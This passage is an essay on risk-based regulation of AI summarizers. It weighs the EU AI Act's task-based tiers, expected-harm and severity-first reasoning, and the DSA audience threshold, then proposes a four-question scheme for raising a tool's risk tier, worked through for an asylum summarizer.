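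Gasiola and colleagues find this reasoning in the AI Act. In their account, the law is based on first weighing a system's possible harm against the value of its purpose, and then the benefit of regulating it against the burden on companies and authorities. It leaves minimal-risk systems alone because the burden would outweigh the benefit, even though some risk remains.

Classifying systems by task or purpose also lets a company know which class its system is in before releasing it. The European Commission defends the closed list in Annex III on this ground. Only a formal amendment can add a use to the list, which keeps the rules targeted and spares most systems in the listed areas. The classification also has the same effect in every member state. In *AI Risk Assessment*, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024) criticise the Act's categories but credit risk-based regulation with making legislators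 state their priorities, distributing compliance costs according to danger, and letting regulators act before they have complete knowledge.

Some evidence suggests the Act is harder to apply than this implies. For *Self-Service or Not*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) built a web tool that leads users through the Act's classification rules, and 78 employees of a large industrial company tried it on AI systems. Half of those who answered a survey after the first round felt confident about using the tool on their own. In the second round, 21 of 67 had difficulty with particular questions. The question that caused the most trouble was whether EU product-safety law required an outside assessment of their system, and others had trouble with terms such as "safety component". The study did not check how many people reached the right answer.

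These difficulties arise mostly because classification under the Act depends on purpose and context. A rule that placed all summarizers in the low tier would avoid them. Rules that track harm more closely are harder to apply, which is the best practical argument for sorting by task. The employees in the study also had more trouble with systems that had many functions or were still in development, and such systems include general assistants that summarize whatever the user pastes in.

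A regulator that minimised total harm could ignore 375 asylum applicants because a small improvement in a popular news assistant would reduce the total more. Many people would reject this, since no number of wasted hours makes up for sending someone back to danger. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act takes a "severity-first" approach, in which a regulator first asks how severe the possible harm is and considers its probability only for uses that pass a threshold of severity. They think this suits fundamental rights, which limit what companies and governments may do to a person.

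It also avoids a problem with relying on expected harm alone. A one-in-a-million catastrophe can have a lower expected harm than a daily nuisance, so a regulator who looked only at probability times severity could put the catastrophe in the lowest tier.

Severity-first reasoning supports the list in Annex III better than it supports the exemption for summaries. It explains why asylum decisions are on the list and news is not. But it also considers probability after severity, a step the European Commission's draft does not require. Gasiola and colleagues read Article 6(3) as requiring a concrete assessment of a system's risk. Under the draft, a provider needs only to show that the system performs one of four kinds of task. An asylum summarizer can therefore meet the severity threshold and still leave the high-risk class before anyone has estimated how often it goes wrong.

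### The case against

Knowing that the task is summarization does not determine any of the five terms in the formula. The number of summaries in the examples ranges from 50,000 to a billion. The same language model had a hallucination rate of a few percent on short news stories and over 10% on longer documents. Whether an omission matters and how likely someone is to notice it both depend on the reader. Severity depends on the decision that follows.

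Knowing that an AI system's task is summarization rules out some accidents, because a summarizer doesn't move money or delete files, and there is a source to check its summary against. But the harm it could still cause varies far too widely for one tier.

The objection applies fully to an organisation that approves "summarization" as a category, but only partly to the AI Act, where the intended purpose gives a rough idea of how severe the harm could be. The Act comes closest to sorting by task in the Article 6(3) filter, which determines the risk class of an asylum summarizer.

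Novelli and colleagues object that the Act's categories are static. They propose to assess AI systems in realistic scenarios, with a method adapted from research on climate change. It looks at four things, shown here for the asylum summarizer:

- **Hazard:** what can go wrong, such as a changed date or a missing threat.
- **Exposure:** what is at stake, here the applicant's right to asylum and privacy.
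- **Vulnerability:** what makes the person easier to harm, such as trauma, a language barrier or having no lawyer.
- **Response:** what already limits the damage, such as an official who reads the transcript, or an appeal.

The next step is to determine how these factors affect one another. Some add up, some make each other worse, and some set off further problems. For instance, an omission is more dangerous if the applicant never sees the summary. The earlier calculation with interpreters is an example of an interaction that doesn't show up in averages.

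Under this method, the same system could be high-risk in one scenario and minimal-risk in another. The assessor would also test whether a category's duties are grossly disproportionate to the protection they provide, and would count the risks that regulation itself creates. These include the risks of whatever replaces a banned system, such as tired officials who might write worse summaries than the software.

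The method's flexibility is also its main drawback. Two competent assessors could describe the scenario differently and reach different tiers, so a company could not be sure of its duties before launch. Novelli and colleagues worked from drafts of the Act and suggest their method partly as a way to implement it, so they do not reject tiers altogether.

Providers also have a motive to classify their own systems as low-risk. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking" and explain that if a provider estimates the probability of harm from the harms it has observed, it has a reason to collect as little data as possible. A company that has never audited a summary has never seen an error, so it would estimate the probability of harm as zero.

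They recommend that regulators ask for estimates under more than one interpretation. For example, with two faulty notes out of 25, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 26%, which would put the patient record's total harm between 500,000 and 13 million points. A provider would prefer the lower figure, and a cautious regulator would prefer the higher one.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) observes that no major framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms, so authorities have no agreed number to check a provider's claim against. It also summarises law professor Martin Ebers's objections that the Act's categories are fixed in advance and inflexible, and that providers largely certify themselves without independent technical scrutiny. Ebers's *Truly Risk Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) acknowledges support from CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology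 companies, so criticism of the Act does not come only from people who want stricter rules.

Small harms to many people can escape because of the way one defines the event. Any single answer from the news assistant in the example has a 0.135% chance of containing a missed error that matters, or about one in 740. Someone who reads 63 answers a year has a chance of

1 − 0.99865⁶³ ≈ 8%

of meeting at least one, and across all users it happens 1.35 million times. Gasiola and colleagues use social media to make the same point: each post may do almost nothing to a user's mental health, but the posts add up. All three figures are correct, and a provider that wants a low tier will cite the first.

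*An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) raises the more basic objection that tiers rest on subjective judgements about how much harm is acceptable, and to whom. It adds that multiplying probability by impact fails when uncertainty is very great. Both points apply equally to the expected-harm formula, because its severity scores are subjective and the 600-fold range for patient records reflects that kind of uncertainty. The formula's advantage is that it puts the judgements in a table where others can dispute them.

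### Sorting by influence, audience, error rate or incidents

A regulator could ask how much weight a summary carries in a decision, as the US government does for its own agencies, or whether it plays any part in one, as Canada does. Either test could put the asylum file in a stricter class, and a similar rule for hospitals could cover the patient record. Neither test would cover the news assistant, because its readers do not make official decisions. The US test also depends on how staff use the summary, which can change after an agency has classified the tool.

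The EU's Digital Services Act sets tiers by audience size, with its strictest rules for platforms and search engines that have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine, a first for an AI chatbot according to Hajdari. OpenAI must assess each year how the service could affect matters such as elections, fundamental rights and users' wellbeing, submit to independent audits, and share data with regulators and approved researchers. These duties apply from January 2027, according to *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). OpenAI can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover if it does not comply.

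This is the only test that covers the news assistant because of its size, and it may also produce better figures for the formula. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using the law's data-access rules to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Researchers could use the same rules to find out how many news answers ChatGPT gives and how often people open the sources.

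An audience threshold has obvious gaps, however. A summarizer for 50,000 asylum files will never come near 45 million users. An assistant with 4.5 million users would also fall below the threshold, even if it made ten times as many errors per user and so did as much total harm as an assistant with 45 million. ChatGPT's designation rests on its search function, but people also use it without searching the web, for example to summarize a document they paste in. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function might count as a related system that OpenAI has to assess, but this is unsettled.

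A tier based on the measured error rate would reward providers for making better summarizers, which none of the other tests does directly. But an error rate can be misleading because it leaves out how severe the errors are. If an asylum summarizer had errors in only 1% of its summaries, a tenth of the rate assumed for meeting notes, it would still do 200 times as much harm per summary as the meeting summarizer. Error rates are also expensive to measure, and the measurements go out of date.

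Regulators could instead leave summarizers in the low tier until someone reports harm. This takes little effort and relies on real events instead of predictions, but someone has to be harmed before the tier changes. It worked tolerably well for Apple's notification summaries, because the errors were public and the BBC complained. It would work badly for omissions, because the people affected rarely discover them. Home Office staff submitted only seven reports about asylum summaries in four months, fewer than the number of unfit summaries specialists found in a small sample.

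### Questions that can raise the tier

An organisation can keep most of the savings from sorting by task if it uses the task only to set the starting tier. Every summarizer begins in the low tier, which carries no special duties, and can move up depending on the answers to a few questions about its use. The middle tier might require a yearly audit of real summaries. The high tier might add an independent test before launch and a right for people to see and correct summaries about them.

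*HALF* (2025), a scheme for testing the fairness of language models, sorts their uses by whether people can easily undo the harm, whether the use affects vulnerable groups, and how quickly bias turns into harm. The questions below draw on the first two criteria and add audience size and evidence.

| Question | Effect of answering yes |
|---|---|
| 1. Does anyone use the summary to make a decision about a particular person's rights, income, health or safety? | Middle tier |
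| 2. Would a wrong decision be hard to reverse, or hard for that person to challenge? | High tier, if the answer to question 1 is also yes |
| 3. Do more than a million people a month read the summaries? | At least the middle tier |
| 4. Has an independent audit of real cases, omissions included, shown that no more serious errors get past the reader than before the tool arrived? | One tier lower |

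"Don't know" counts as yes for the first three questions and as no for the last. This leads to a higher tier, so an organisation has a reason to find out the answer. In Canada's questionnaire, not knowing an answer can lower the score.

The answers for the Home Office's asylum summarizer are fairly clear:

1. Yes. Officials use the summaries when they decide whether someone may stay in Britain.
2. Yes. An applicant can appeal, but few can challenge an omission in a summary they have never seen, and removal from the country may be impossible to undo.
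3. No. Only the officials who handle the case read each summary.
4. No. The department's own specialists have sampled the summaries, but it has no plans for an independent audit, and nobody has measured how many errors officials catch.

The summarizer therefore belongs in the high tier, although the European Commission's draft would exempt a similar tool in the EU. The Home Office could move it to the middle tier with a good audit result. The audit should be easy to pass if officials read every transcript carefully, as the department says they do.

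Answering four questions might take ten minutes per tool, or 50 hours for an organisation with 300 tools. That is far less time than auditing every tool would take, but more than approving "summarization" once. The questions also need careful wording, because some employees in the study by Schnitzer and colleagues misclassified their systems by thinking about possible misuse when the question was about intended use. The employees consulted definitions and examples more than any other help, so each question should include both.

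The scheme also has weaknesses. The threshold of a million readers is arbitrary and would exclude a service with 900,000. An office that wants a low tier can answer the first question dishonestly by describing the summary as only background to the decision. Publishing the answers would make this harder, because applicants, patients and staff could dispute them.

For ordinary meeting notes, the answer to all three questions is quickly found to be no, so the tool stays in the low tier without an audit. If the personnel department starts using the same software to summarize disciplinary hearings, the answer to the first question becomes yes, and the tool moves to a higher tier even though its code hasn't changed.
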